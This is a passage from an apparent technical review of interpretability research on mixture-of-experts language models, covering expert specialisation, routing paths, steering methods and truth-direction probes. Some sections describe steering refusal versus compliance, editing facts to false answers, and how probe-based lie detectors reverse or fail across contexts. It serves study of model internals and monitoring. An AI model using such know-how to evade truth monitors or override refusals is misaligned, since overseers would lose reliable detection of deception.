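Bistras and Johnson's own experiment asks whether it helps to know which expert produced an output. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one layer of Gemma, they gave each of the 128 experts its own dictionary of 512 directions, and opened only the dictionaries of the eight experts that the router had selected. For comparison, they assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank in the router's scores, or shuffled the experts' identities anew for each text. The table shows the share of variance that each version explained, both when it reconstructed the experts' outputs and when it had to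 predict them from the layer's input:

| Dictionaries assigned by | Directions available per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, same total size | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, same number available | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Different experts' outputs are thus easier to describe with different sets of directions. The limit of 704 dimensions may explain some of the advantage, but Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much. They also did not check whether several dictionaries contain the same feature along different directions, which would be close to the direct test that is missing. The experiment covers one layer and a short training run, and it doesn't show whether people can interpret the directions.

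*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which experts cannot share directions within a layer. Each expert reads the whole activation but writes only to coordinates reserved for it. In the paper's language models, each of the 768 experts writes to a different one of the 768 coordinates, and the router selects 38 experts. If two experts compute the same feature, they must write it to different coordinates, as in the second row of the apple table.

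The aim was to make the individual coordinates easier to interpret. A language model described each coordinate from texts on which it was highly active, then rated how well the description fitted new texts. To penalise vague descriptions, Mankash and colleagues calculated

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the rating of the coordinate's own description and q is the rating of a description borrowed from another coordinate. The new design scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and a standard mixture of experts 0.268. The standard mixture was much better at predicting text, however, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.417 for the new design and 2.452 for the dense model. It also had about a third more parameters than the new design and used 3% more computation.

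The standard mixture's low score applies only to individual coordinates, so its outputs could still be readable along other directions. Mankash and colleagues found some sign of separation in a small task with 32 hidden causes, where a network had to infer the cause from one noisy pattern and predict another. Although the standard experts could write anywhere, their outputs overlapped by only about 0.01 on a normalised scale. The router had learned to send different causes to different experts, so this shows that experts with different jobs used different directions, but not what happens when two experts have the same job.

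### Superposition inside experts

Experts may also affect how much superposition a network needs. Features that go to different experts don't have to share the same neurons, so they can't interfere with each other inside the layer.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in toy networks based on those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input was a list of independent features, any of which could be zero. The network had to compress the list into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the main comparison, a dense network had 20 hidden dimensions for 100 features, and other networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

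The dense network stored more features than it had dimensions. The mixture-of-experts networks stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and their superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. However, they reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

As a feature becomes rarer or less important, dense toy networks switch abruptly between not representing it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues found that these transitions are mostly gradual in models with two or more experts. They conclude that it is misleading to think of a mixture of experts as a collection of small dense networks.

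They then examined 1,000 experts from 100 networks with ten experts each. With ordinary random initial weights, 461 experts represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and 152 two or more. The experts with one clean feature received about 10% of all inputs on average, 18% of the inputs that contained their feature, and 67% of those that contained only that feature. The other features in an input therefore strongly influence which expert processes a given feature.

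Each expert in these networks has its own weights, so the hidden direction of a feature can differ between experts. The output direction is the same for all of them because the toy task requires every expert to reconstruct the feature at the same place in the output list. Language model training has no such requirement. The toy features are also artificial and independent, and the networks have no attention, so Chaudhari and colleagues consider it uncertain whether their results carry over to large models.

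In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for a similar difference in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and computer code, and trained probes that could use only 1 to 64 neurons. For each concept, they kept the result from the best layer and, in models with experts, the best expert.

A single neuron in an expert was often almost as good as 64 neurons. Single neurons did much worse in dense models, which suggests that more of the neurons in those models respond to several unrelated things. The total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. Single neurons also did better in models that select a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which selects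 25%.

The test favours the experts by giving each expert's probes only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If most of those tokens have the concept, even a probe that always predicts "yes" gets a high F1 score. In normal use, too, a neuron in an expert can respond only when the router selects that expert, just as the later neurons respond only when Pythia's German neuron is active. The neuron may therefore seem to detect one thing because it never processes other tokens that would activate it.

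This result is compatible with the low readability that Mankash and colleagues measured in a standard mixture of experts. Herbst and colleagues examined neurons inside an expert, while Mankash and colleagues examined the coordinates of the layer's combined output. Those coordinates can be hard to read even when the neurons are clean, because each neuron can write along a direction that spans many coordinates.

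### Whether single experts have a clear role

If each expert had one clear role, we could easily tell from the router's choice what is happening to a token. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do have such roles, but as narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

Researchers gave a language model 20 texts in which an expert had written especially strongly to the residual stream, along with the words the expert made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second language model then used the description to distinguish ten texts on which the expert was active from ten on which it was not. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8 on this test. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

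They also wrote new test sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, based only on the experts' descriptions. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the right expert, but random selection would include that expert only 12.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that specialisation comes from the arrangement of activations and not from the router itself. If R is the matrix whose rows are the router vectors, the scores of two tokens can differ by at most

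‖Rhᵢ − Rhⱼ‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

where ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar activations must therefore have similar scores. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version, which uses only the directions along which activations vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different activations can also have similar scores.

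One study shows that expert use often doesn't follow the content of a text in the way a person would expect. It took solutions that many different models had written to 30 competition problems and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which is no more than solutions to different problems by the same model shared. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used the same experts while the model processed them as input. Expert use diverged only when the model generated its answer to the question.

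However, experts could still be specialised even if this argument about where specialisation comes from is correct. If a model represents "inside a LaTeX bracket" along one direction, a linear router can learn to send such tokens to one expert. The 60% overlap is also compatible with narrow roles, because it pools all the tokens of a long solution, and an expert that closes brackets would be useful for almost any mathematics problem.

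Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that experts do specialise, but each in a collection of unrelated features, which they call superposed specialisation. They argue that unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. They also argue that a small training batch may contain only a few subjects, in which case the penalty for uneven expert use encourages the router to spread each subject over many experts.

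To test the idea, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert. They had a language model describe each feature, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into:

| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| If each expert had a single domain | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 15 | 10.8 |
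| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| If features were assigned at random | 16.6 |
| If every feature had its own cluster | 20 |

An expert's features are more closely related than random ones, but they cover many subjects. One expert responds both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. The two reference values, 1 and 16.6, are only rough guides. A broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so requiring exactly 1 is a strict test of the single-domain view. The value 16.6 assumes that all clusters are the same size, and it would be lower if they were not.

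Lasy and colleagues then had a language model combine an expert's features into one explanation, and measured how well another model could use it to predict whether the router would select the expert. They compared this with Herbst and colleagues' method and with a simple list of the tokens that most often go to the expert. The F1 scores were:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
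| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Herbst and colleagues' descriptions score much lower here than in their own study, largely because the tests differ. In the original test, half of the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The positive examples were those on which the expert wrote most strongly. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive examples for every 85 negative ones, and any token the router sent to the expert could count as positive. Both findings can therefore be true, because an expert may have a clear role in the texts where it has the most influence and many other roles elsewhere. Even the best explanations are far from fully explaining when the router selects an expert.

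Superposed specialisation doesn't contradict the toy-network results either. As Lasy and colleagues point out, Chaudhari and colleagues measured how cleanly an expert's weights represent its features, not how closely those features are related. An expert could handle both C/C++ directives and herbs while representing them on separate neurons.

### Expert paths

A token passes through experts in every layer. Ye and colleagues call the full sequence of experts an expert path, and it may be easier to understand than any single expert. They examined the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 500 examples in which it marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or an explanation, or separated hours from minutes. The same token followed visibly different paths through the model's 48 layers in these three uses.

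To see what determines a path, Ye and colleagues split each activation into two perpendicular parts:

h = h_visible + h_blind

The visible part lies in the space spanned by the router's vectors rₑ, and the blind part is perpendicular to all of them. Only the visible part can affect the scores at that layer. It has at most as many dimensions as there are experts, which in gpt-oss-20b is 32 out of 2,880.

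They then trained probes on each part to predict which expert would have the highest score. The approximate accuracies across six models were:

| Probe on | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The directions that control routing therefore change from layer to layer, and information that can't affect one router helps determine what the next one does. The blind part's 67% is another example of a probe detecting something a network doesn't use. By construction, the blind part has no effect on the choice of expert in that layer, but it is correlated with the part that does.

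Language, token identity and position in the text are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers, so paths through those layers might group words by meaning rather than form. Ye and colleagues tested this on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text in gpt-oss-20b, tracking each token's top-scoring expert through layers 8 to 16. One path contained words for nutritional substances in all three languages, such as "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

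A path is a much finer category than an expert, since nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. This makes coherent groups less surprising. For a fairer comparison, Ye and colleagues sorted the visible part, the blind part and the whole activation into 32 clusters per layer, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. An automated judge rated about 95% or more of the groups as interpretable for all three, so coherence alone doesn't distinguish the visible part from the other two.

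Groups based on the blind part mostly repeated the same word, while those based on the visible part brought together different words with a similar function. Ten tokens sampled from a group included, on average, 4.3 different tokens for groups based on the visible part, 1.4 for the whole activation and 1.1 for the blind part.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steers a model by forcing tokens along chosen paths. It also found that related tokens share experts. Tokens about religion were routed to the same expert in a layer much more often than generic tokens were (0.47 compared with 0.19 on its measure of agreement). These results describe which experts process a token, but don't establish whether a feature's direction in the residual stream differs between paths.

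### What expert choices reveal about the text

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, asked how much someone could learn about a text from the list of selected experts, without seeing any activations. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer uses 4 of 32 experts for each token. There are 35,960 possible selections, so the choice carries at most about 15.1 bits per layer, or 363 bits per token over 24 layers.

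The router uses some combinations of experts much more often than others, which lowers the maximum information its choices can carry. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of the choices in each layer, and the sum over all layers was 206 bits. This is still an upper bound, because choices in different layers are correlated and the sum counts their shared information more than once. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits, so the bound is consistent with the choices identifying every token, but it doesn't show that they do.

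Nuriyev and Kulp trained decoders to identify tokens from their expert choices, using 100 million tokens of web text. A small network given the choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A transformer given the choices for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2%. The transformer could also use learned patterns of which words tend to follow each other, so not all of the improvement comes from information in the choices. They conclude that operators should protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text.

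This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that routers mostly ignore token identity in the middle layers. The decoders used all 24 layers, and token identity influences routing more in the first and last ones. They also used all four selected experts, not just the one with the highest score.

A fixed set of experts can also serve as a rough detector for some behaviours, even if each of those experts has unrelated roles too. For each of several reasoning behaviours, such as reflecting on earlier steps or drawing a conclusion, *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) picked the ten experts most associated with it in one dataset, then used how often the router selected them to detect the same behaviour in other datasets. The average AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reflection was the easiest to detect (0.86), and carrying out a step was harder (0.63). Ignoring the first five tokens of each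 passage, which often contain telltale phrases, lowered the average only to 0.72.

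## Steering mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, the same weights process every activation, with or without an added steering vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router reads the activation after the addition, so the vector can also change which experts run.

### Two effects of one vector

Suppose someone adds a steering vector d to the activation h just before a router, whose vectors rₑ again form the rows of the matrix R. Two things change:

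1. The selected experts receive h + d instead of h.
2. The router's scores become R(h + d) = Rh + Rd, so it may select different experts or give the same ones different weights.

In the earlier "apple" example, the router vectors were (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0), and the word had the activation (1, 1, 0, 0) in a recipe and (1, −1, 0, 0) in code. Adding d = (0, −2, 0, 1) turns the recipe activation into (1, −1, 0, 1). The scores for experts 1 and 2 change from 2 and −2 to −2 and 2, so the token moves from expert 1 to expert 2. Adding the same vector in code doesn't change the routing, because the token was already going to expert 2.

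If the router switches from expert e to expert e′, each with a weight of 1, the layer's output changes by

[fₑ(h + d) − fₑ(h)] + [fₑ′(h + d) − fₑ(h + d)]

The first bracket is the original expert's response to the vector, the only term a dense layer would have. The second is the difference between two experts' outputs, which can be large even if d is small and just large enough to change which expert the router chooses.

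The scores stay the same if Rd = 0, which means that d is perpendicular to every router vector. A projection can enforce this. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the router vectors. Then QQᵀd is the part of d that the router can read, and subtracting it leaves

d⊥ = d − QQᵀd

Every rₑ lies in the space that Q spans, so rₑ · QQᵀd = rₑ · d and rₑ · d⊥ = 0. In the example, the router's scores depend only on the second component, so the projection turns (0, −2, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 0, 1). The router still sends "apple" in the recipe to expert 1, which still receives the 1 in the fourth component. Requiring rₑ · d⊥ = 0 is stricter than necessary, since adding the same amount to every score would also leave the selection and the softmax weights unchanged.

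A router can read at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so removing the part it can read from a random vector would take away only about 1% or 6% of the vector's squared length, respectively. A real steering vector may lose more, because a vector computed from activations may well be large in the dimensions the router weights most. Ye and colleagues found that routers put their largest weights on the dimensions where activations are largest. A probe using only the largest 2% of dimensions could predict the top-scoring expert with roughly 30 to 80% accuracy.

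### Why later layers can still drift

The projection prevents routing changes only at the layer where it is applied. The vector d⊥ carries through the residual stream to the next router, whose scores depend on different directions. If that router had a vector (0, 0, 0, 3), the 1 in the fourth component of d⊥ would raise that vector's score by 3. This is a realistic worry because d⊥ lies entirely in the blind part, which best predicted the next layer's expert in Ye and colleagues' probes.

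One could try to make d perpendicular to every router vector at once. gpt-oss-20b has 24 × 32 = 768 router vectors in 2,880 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,112 dimensions to choose from. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 router vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so there may be no such direction. Even where one exists, adding d can still change later routing, because experts and attention heads respond non-linearly to it and their outputs can contain components along later router vectors.

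Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, published in August, therefore add a correction. They first run the model without steering and store its activations h⁰. At two-thirds or more of the layers, they then replace the steered activation h′ with

h⁰ + (I − QQᵀ)(h′ − h⁰)

where I is the identity matrix. The router sees what it would have seen without steering, and everything it can't read comes from the steered run. In Mixtral-8x7B, one steering vector without these measures shifted the router scores by a cosine distance of 0.04 at layer 17 and 0.12 at layer 27. With the projection and the correction, the distance was below 0.00001 at most of the last 16 layers and never above 0.004. This requires an extra run of the model for each input. The added vector is still fixed, but the correction depends on the input.

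Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* that expert switches in later layers contributed little to the average size of an intervention's effect but made individual effects hard to predict. They replaced one active expert at each of two or three layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and measured the change in the score gap between two possible answers. When they held the later layers to their original experts, the average size of the effect was still 91% of its normal value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma. In Qwen, an estimate based on derivatives was off by 0.055 on average when later layers could switch experts, and by 0.0002 when they couldn't. Zhang and colleagues added vectors at 16 to 30 layers, which could cause far more switching than replacing two or three experts.

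### Whether different behaviour needs different experts

The case for preserving a model's routing is stronger if the model can behave differently without using different experts. Zhang and colleagues compared texts in which a model refuses a request with texts in which it complies with the same request. For each layer, they identified the eight experts with the most weight over the whole response. In gpt-oss-20b, refusal and compliance with the same request shared an average of 7.92 of these eight experts, while refusals of different requests shared 5.34. The difference was similar in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (7.84 and 5.79) but small in Qwen3-30B-A3B (7.18 and 6.71).

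They also put a prefix that induces refusal before coding and translation requests. The prefix barely changed how the requests' tokens were distributed over experts, with a divergence of 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, where 0 means identical. The divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.41. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the tokens compared with and without the prefix are the same words, and the model hasn't started its response yet. The translation requests also came from a Cherokee–English dataset, so the two groups may differ in language as well as task.

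Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing mostly follows the content of a request, and that steering should not change the routing. They acknowledge that some experts may still be associated with particular behaviours. Averaging over a whole response could easily hide a few such experts.

### Truthfulness and factual editing

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used 200 questions to compute the steering vectors and another 200 to test them. The score is the share of questions on which the model assigns the truthful answer a higher probability than any alternative.

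On CounterFact, the aim is to make a model assign a higher probability to a new, false answer to a factual question than to the old, true one. Each of 200 facts has its own vector, computed from five phrasings of the question paired with the old and the new answer. Efficacy is the share of facts for which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Locality is the share of neighbouring facts for which the old answer correctly remains more probable.

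The table gives averages over the six models. RepE is an existing method that does not account for routing. The other three vectors use the projection and the correction. The discriminant vector gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary. The covariance-adjusted vector adjusts the difference of means for the spread of the two classes.

| Steering | TruthfulQA | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact locality |
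|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Difference of means, routing preserved | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Discriminant vector, routing preserved | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| Covariance-adjusted vector, routing preserved | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The improvement from 41.0% to 58.6% on TruthfulQA is large, but much of it depends on the type of vector. An ordinary difference-of-means vector reaches only 46.5% with routing preserved. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of preserving routing on a different task but not on TruthfulQA, so it is unclear how much preserving routing contributes to either result in the table.

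The factual edits are also imprecise despite their high efficacy, so preserving the path through the experts doesn't confine an edit to one fact. The best vector has an efficacy of 96.3% but a locality of only 22.9%, which is not far from the 100% and 0% that a vector would have if it made the new answer more likely everywhere.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

In November 2026, *What MoE Routing Controls* reported the opposite experiment, which adds nothing to the activations and changes only the router's scores. It works as follows:

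1. Run a few example tokens through the model and record each one's top-scoring expert in every layer.
2. In each layer, choose the expert that most of the examples share. Together these experts form the target path.
3. While the model generates text, add a constant, usually 8, to the target expert's score in a range of layers. The router still chooses the other experts.

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, where colons in Python type annotations and in clock times follow different expert paths. After a colon as in "total:", the model normally writes a type such as "float". Forcing the colon and the tokens after it onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792, while a random path with the same constant gave a share of 0.018. The outputs included strings such as "188108824081", which is not a time, so the path carried the format better than the meaning.

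A path for religion had a weaker effect. The researchers built it from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", so it couldn't work by repeating the tokens it came from. The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as on a random path for one list of words, and 12.4 times as high for a second list. The effect on the first list was larger than with any of 30 random paths, but the generated text hardly changed.

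The paper suggests that formats reinforce themselves, because each digit makes another digit more likely. This is supported by the finding that forcing only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 0.60. But the difference in how much the two paths raised probabilities may be enough to explain the results. The clock-time path raised the probability of its tokens to more than 40%, while the religion path raised the total probability of religion words only from about 0.12% to 0.83% per token, for an expected rate of about one religion word in every six 20-token outputs.

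Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly to steering. Law responded weakly, and the other six, including medicine and food, didn't respond reliably. The path for nature made words about religion more likely and words about nature less likely. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor their distinctiveness explained the differences.

### Gate weight

The constant selects the target expert and, because the router turns scores into weights, also raises that expert's weight to about 0.96. An expert that ranks first without the constant has a weight of about 0.42. The layer's output therefore comes almost entirely from the target expert, with little contribution from the other seven.

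To separate the two effects, the researchers inserted either the religion expert or a random one at chosen weights. At a weight of 0.42 (0.55 after a final rescaling), the religion expert raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its normal value. At 0.125 (0.27 after rescaling), an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. The random expert didn't raise the probability above normal at any weight. Experts that matched the religion experts in how often the router used them, or in the size of their outputs, didn't reproduce the full effect. The choice of expert therefore determines which words become more likely, and the weight determines by how much. On the second list of religion words, the effect at 0.42 was not statistically significant.

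Gate weight also complicates comparisons between models. In OLMoE, the weights of the selected experts don't have to add up to one, so the constant raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. At that total, the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When the researchers kept the total at its usual value, the path raised the share from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. With the religion path, religion words appeared at 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek's shared experts might limit the effect of any single expert, but the models differ in too many ways to tell.

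### Experts that write along a single direction

Very simple experts make it easier to see why the choice of expert affects the output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (April 2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak examined small models with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads along one direction and writes along another, so choosing a different expert changes the write direction. Multiplying an expert's write direction by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely. For example, one expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior". About 15% of the experts had a clear theme like this.

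The router maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose points lie in the most similar directions. Moving a token's point towards that of an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, with increases on 98% of them. Overwriting the output direction of an expert for place names reduced the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on others.

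Blocking single experts reduced the probability of time words by 34% and of place names by 23%, but had almost no effect on numbers or connecting words, whose experts the router seldom selected on the test prompts. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control because each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer.

Ordinary linear routers allowed similar steering, so geometric routing isn't necessary for control. Its advantage is that one can locate experts in the space without first running examples through the model. Combining two targets worked well when they were in different layers, but within one layer they interfered, and the effect on time words fell from 567% to 41%. These models had at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text. Experts in large models can write along hundreds of directions, so choosing an expert determines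 much less about the output.

### Suppressing and promoting groups of experts

Forcing a path shows what experts can do, but removing experts is a better test of what the model normally uses them for. *What MoE Routing Controls* removed one naturally selected religion or clock-time expert at a time and found no reliable loss compared with removing a similar expert. Other experts may have compensated for the removed one.

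Suppressing many experts at once has clearer effects. *Routes of Reasoning* lowered the scores of experts associated with planning, which shortened the output in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. The median reduction was 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases.

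Suppressing the planning experts changed the model's plans but didn't stop it from planning. Normally, after finding an answer, the model planned to try a new approach as often as it planned to finish (23 cases each). With the planning experts suppressed, it planned to finish in 68 cases and to try a new approach in 11. In one test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the suppressed group was 200 experts, about 3% of the total. A group this small could change a model's behaviour without much effect on the averages that Zhang and colleagues measured.

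Work on languages shows that the layer matters too. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were used mainly for one language, and gave the model maths problems in that language:

| Blocked experts | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| In early layers | 73.1% | 92.0% |
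| In middle layers | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| In late layers | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking the late experts for French reduced the share of answers in French from 88% to under 4%, but the model solved slightly more of the problems. These late experts therefore affect the language of the output much more than the reasoning. The middle layers contain fewer language-specific experts, which may partly explain why blocking those experts had so little effect. Still, the pattern fits Ye and colleagues' finding that routing in the middle layers depends little on language.

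Promoting shared experts in those middle layers can improve accuracy slightly. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified experts that three models used especially often for maths or medicine in English, then raised those experts' routing scores when the models worked in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, with settings tuned for each model. The same kind of edit outside the middle layers reduced accuracy. With a similar method, Chen and colleagues gained 1.9 points using English as the source language and 0.7 points using Chinese.

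### A path to preserve or a carrier of content

These results can be read as showing either that steering should leave the routing path intact or that routing itself carries content. Both readings assume that experts are not interchangeable. If they were, accidental switches between experts would do no harm and forced switches would have no effect. Zhang and colleagues' method removes the difference between experts from the formula for the change in a layer's output, while forcing a path uses that difference.

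The first reading explains how a model can refuse or comply, or prefer a different answer to a factual question, while its routing stays almost the same. Information that routers can't read is enough to change these outputs. The first reading doesn't explain why forcing the clock-time path produces digits, or why suppressing planning experts shortens the output.

The second reading explains both of those results and the switch away from French, but it is less convincing for topics. The religion path needed more weight than an expert usually gets when eight share a layer equally, and it barely changed the text. A forced expert can also promote religion words even if the model normally represents religion mainly in the residual stream. Suppressing groups of experts gives better evidence about normal use, and those results support the second reading for planning and output language.

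A fixed vector can also affect inputs differently even when each input keeps its own path. In the "apple" example, the projected vector (0, 0, 0, 1) reaches expert 1 in the recipe and expert 2 in the code, and the two experts may respond to it in opposite ways. An average TruthfulQA score can't show whether this happens.

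## Directions that change meaning with context

A direction can also change its meaning in a dense model. The best-studied example is the "truth direction", which researchers find by training a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones. Many such probes have been trained. In several experiments, a probe that separated true from false statements almost perfectly in one kind of text reversed them in another. A monitor that used such a probe as a lie detector would therefore be unreliable across different kinds of text.

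### Negated statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

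The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements without "not", but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. The probes from the middle layers worked well on both.

A score near 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5. If the direction carried no information about the truth of negated statements, the probe would rank them at random and score 0.5. It scores 0 only if it ranks every false statement above every true one, which requires the direction to separate them. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights would turn the 0 into a 1. Plain accuracy can hide this, because a reversed probe with a badly placed threshold may label every statement "true" and be right half the time.

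One possible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that detects this match would classify every simple statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If so, "match" would have a fixed direction, like "mine" in the Othello network, while the direction for "true" would depend on a selector, the word "not".

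Yang and colleagues split the part of the activation that depends on truth into a general direction t_G, which stays the same under negation, and a direction t_P, which reverses. If the two are perpendicular and t_P is longer than t_G, a probe trained on simple statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth at layer 7, and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G, the cosine between the truth directions of simple and negated statements is about −0.6 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12.

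Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler introduced the two directions in 2024, but they examined only layer 12 of this model. The two-dimensional code for truth therefore seems to be a temporary stage in the computation. A fixed probe can work on negated statements if it reads a later layer.

The choice of layer may also affect the conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. But Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model, and in the 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, about where the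 two directions are equally strong. The smaller models might have done better a few layers later.

### Instructions and earlier text

A truth direction can change even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. In the early and middle layers, the resulting truth directions had little in common with those from the bare statements, and for simple facts they were almost perpendicular. The different final token didn't explain the change. Several differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so the change seems to come from adding a request for an assessment, regardless of its wording.

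Harder statements also have directions of their own. Some statements said how many cities in a list are in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for lists of five therefore contained the information, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

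*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three probing methods on four models and found that even irrelevant context noticeably shifted a sentence's representation along the truth direction. Moving a premise along this direction also partly determined the position of a related conclusion, which is causal evidence that models use such directions.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found a failure that probably has a different cause. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations for two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement, but poorly when small talk followed it.

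The probes always read the last token, which was now part of the small talk. That token may not have contained the information, just as CodeLlama's last token held little about the boxes the question didn't mention. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens improved the results greatly by ending every conversation with the same request to consider whether it contained a lie. A request to count letters also helped, but less. So part of the improvement comes from making the endings alike, and the rest may come from attention moving the relevant information to the last token.

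### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through single conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences).

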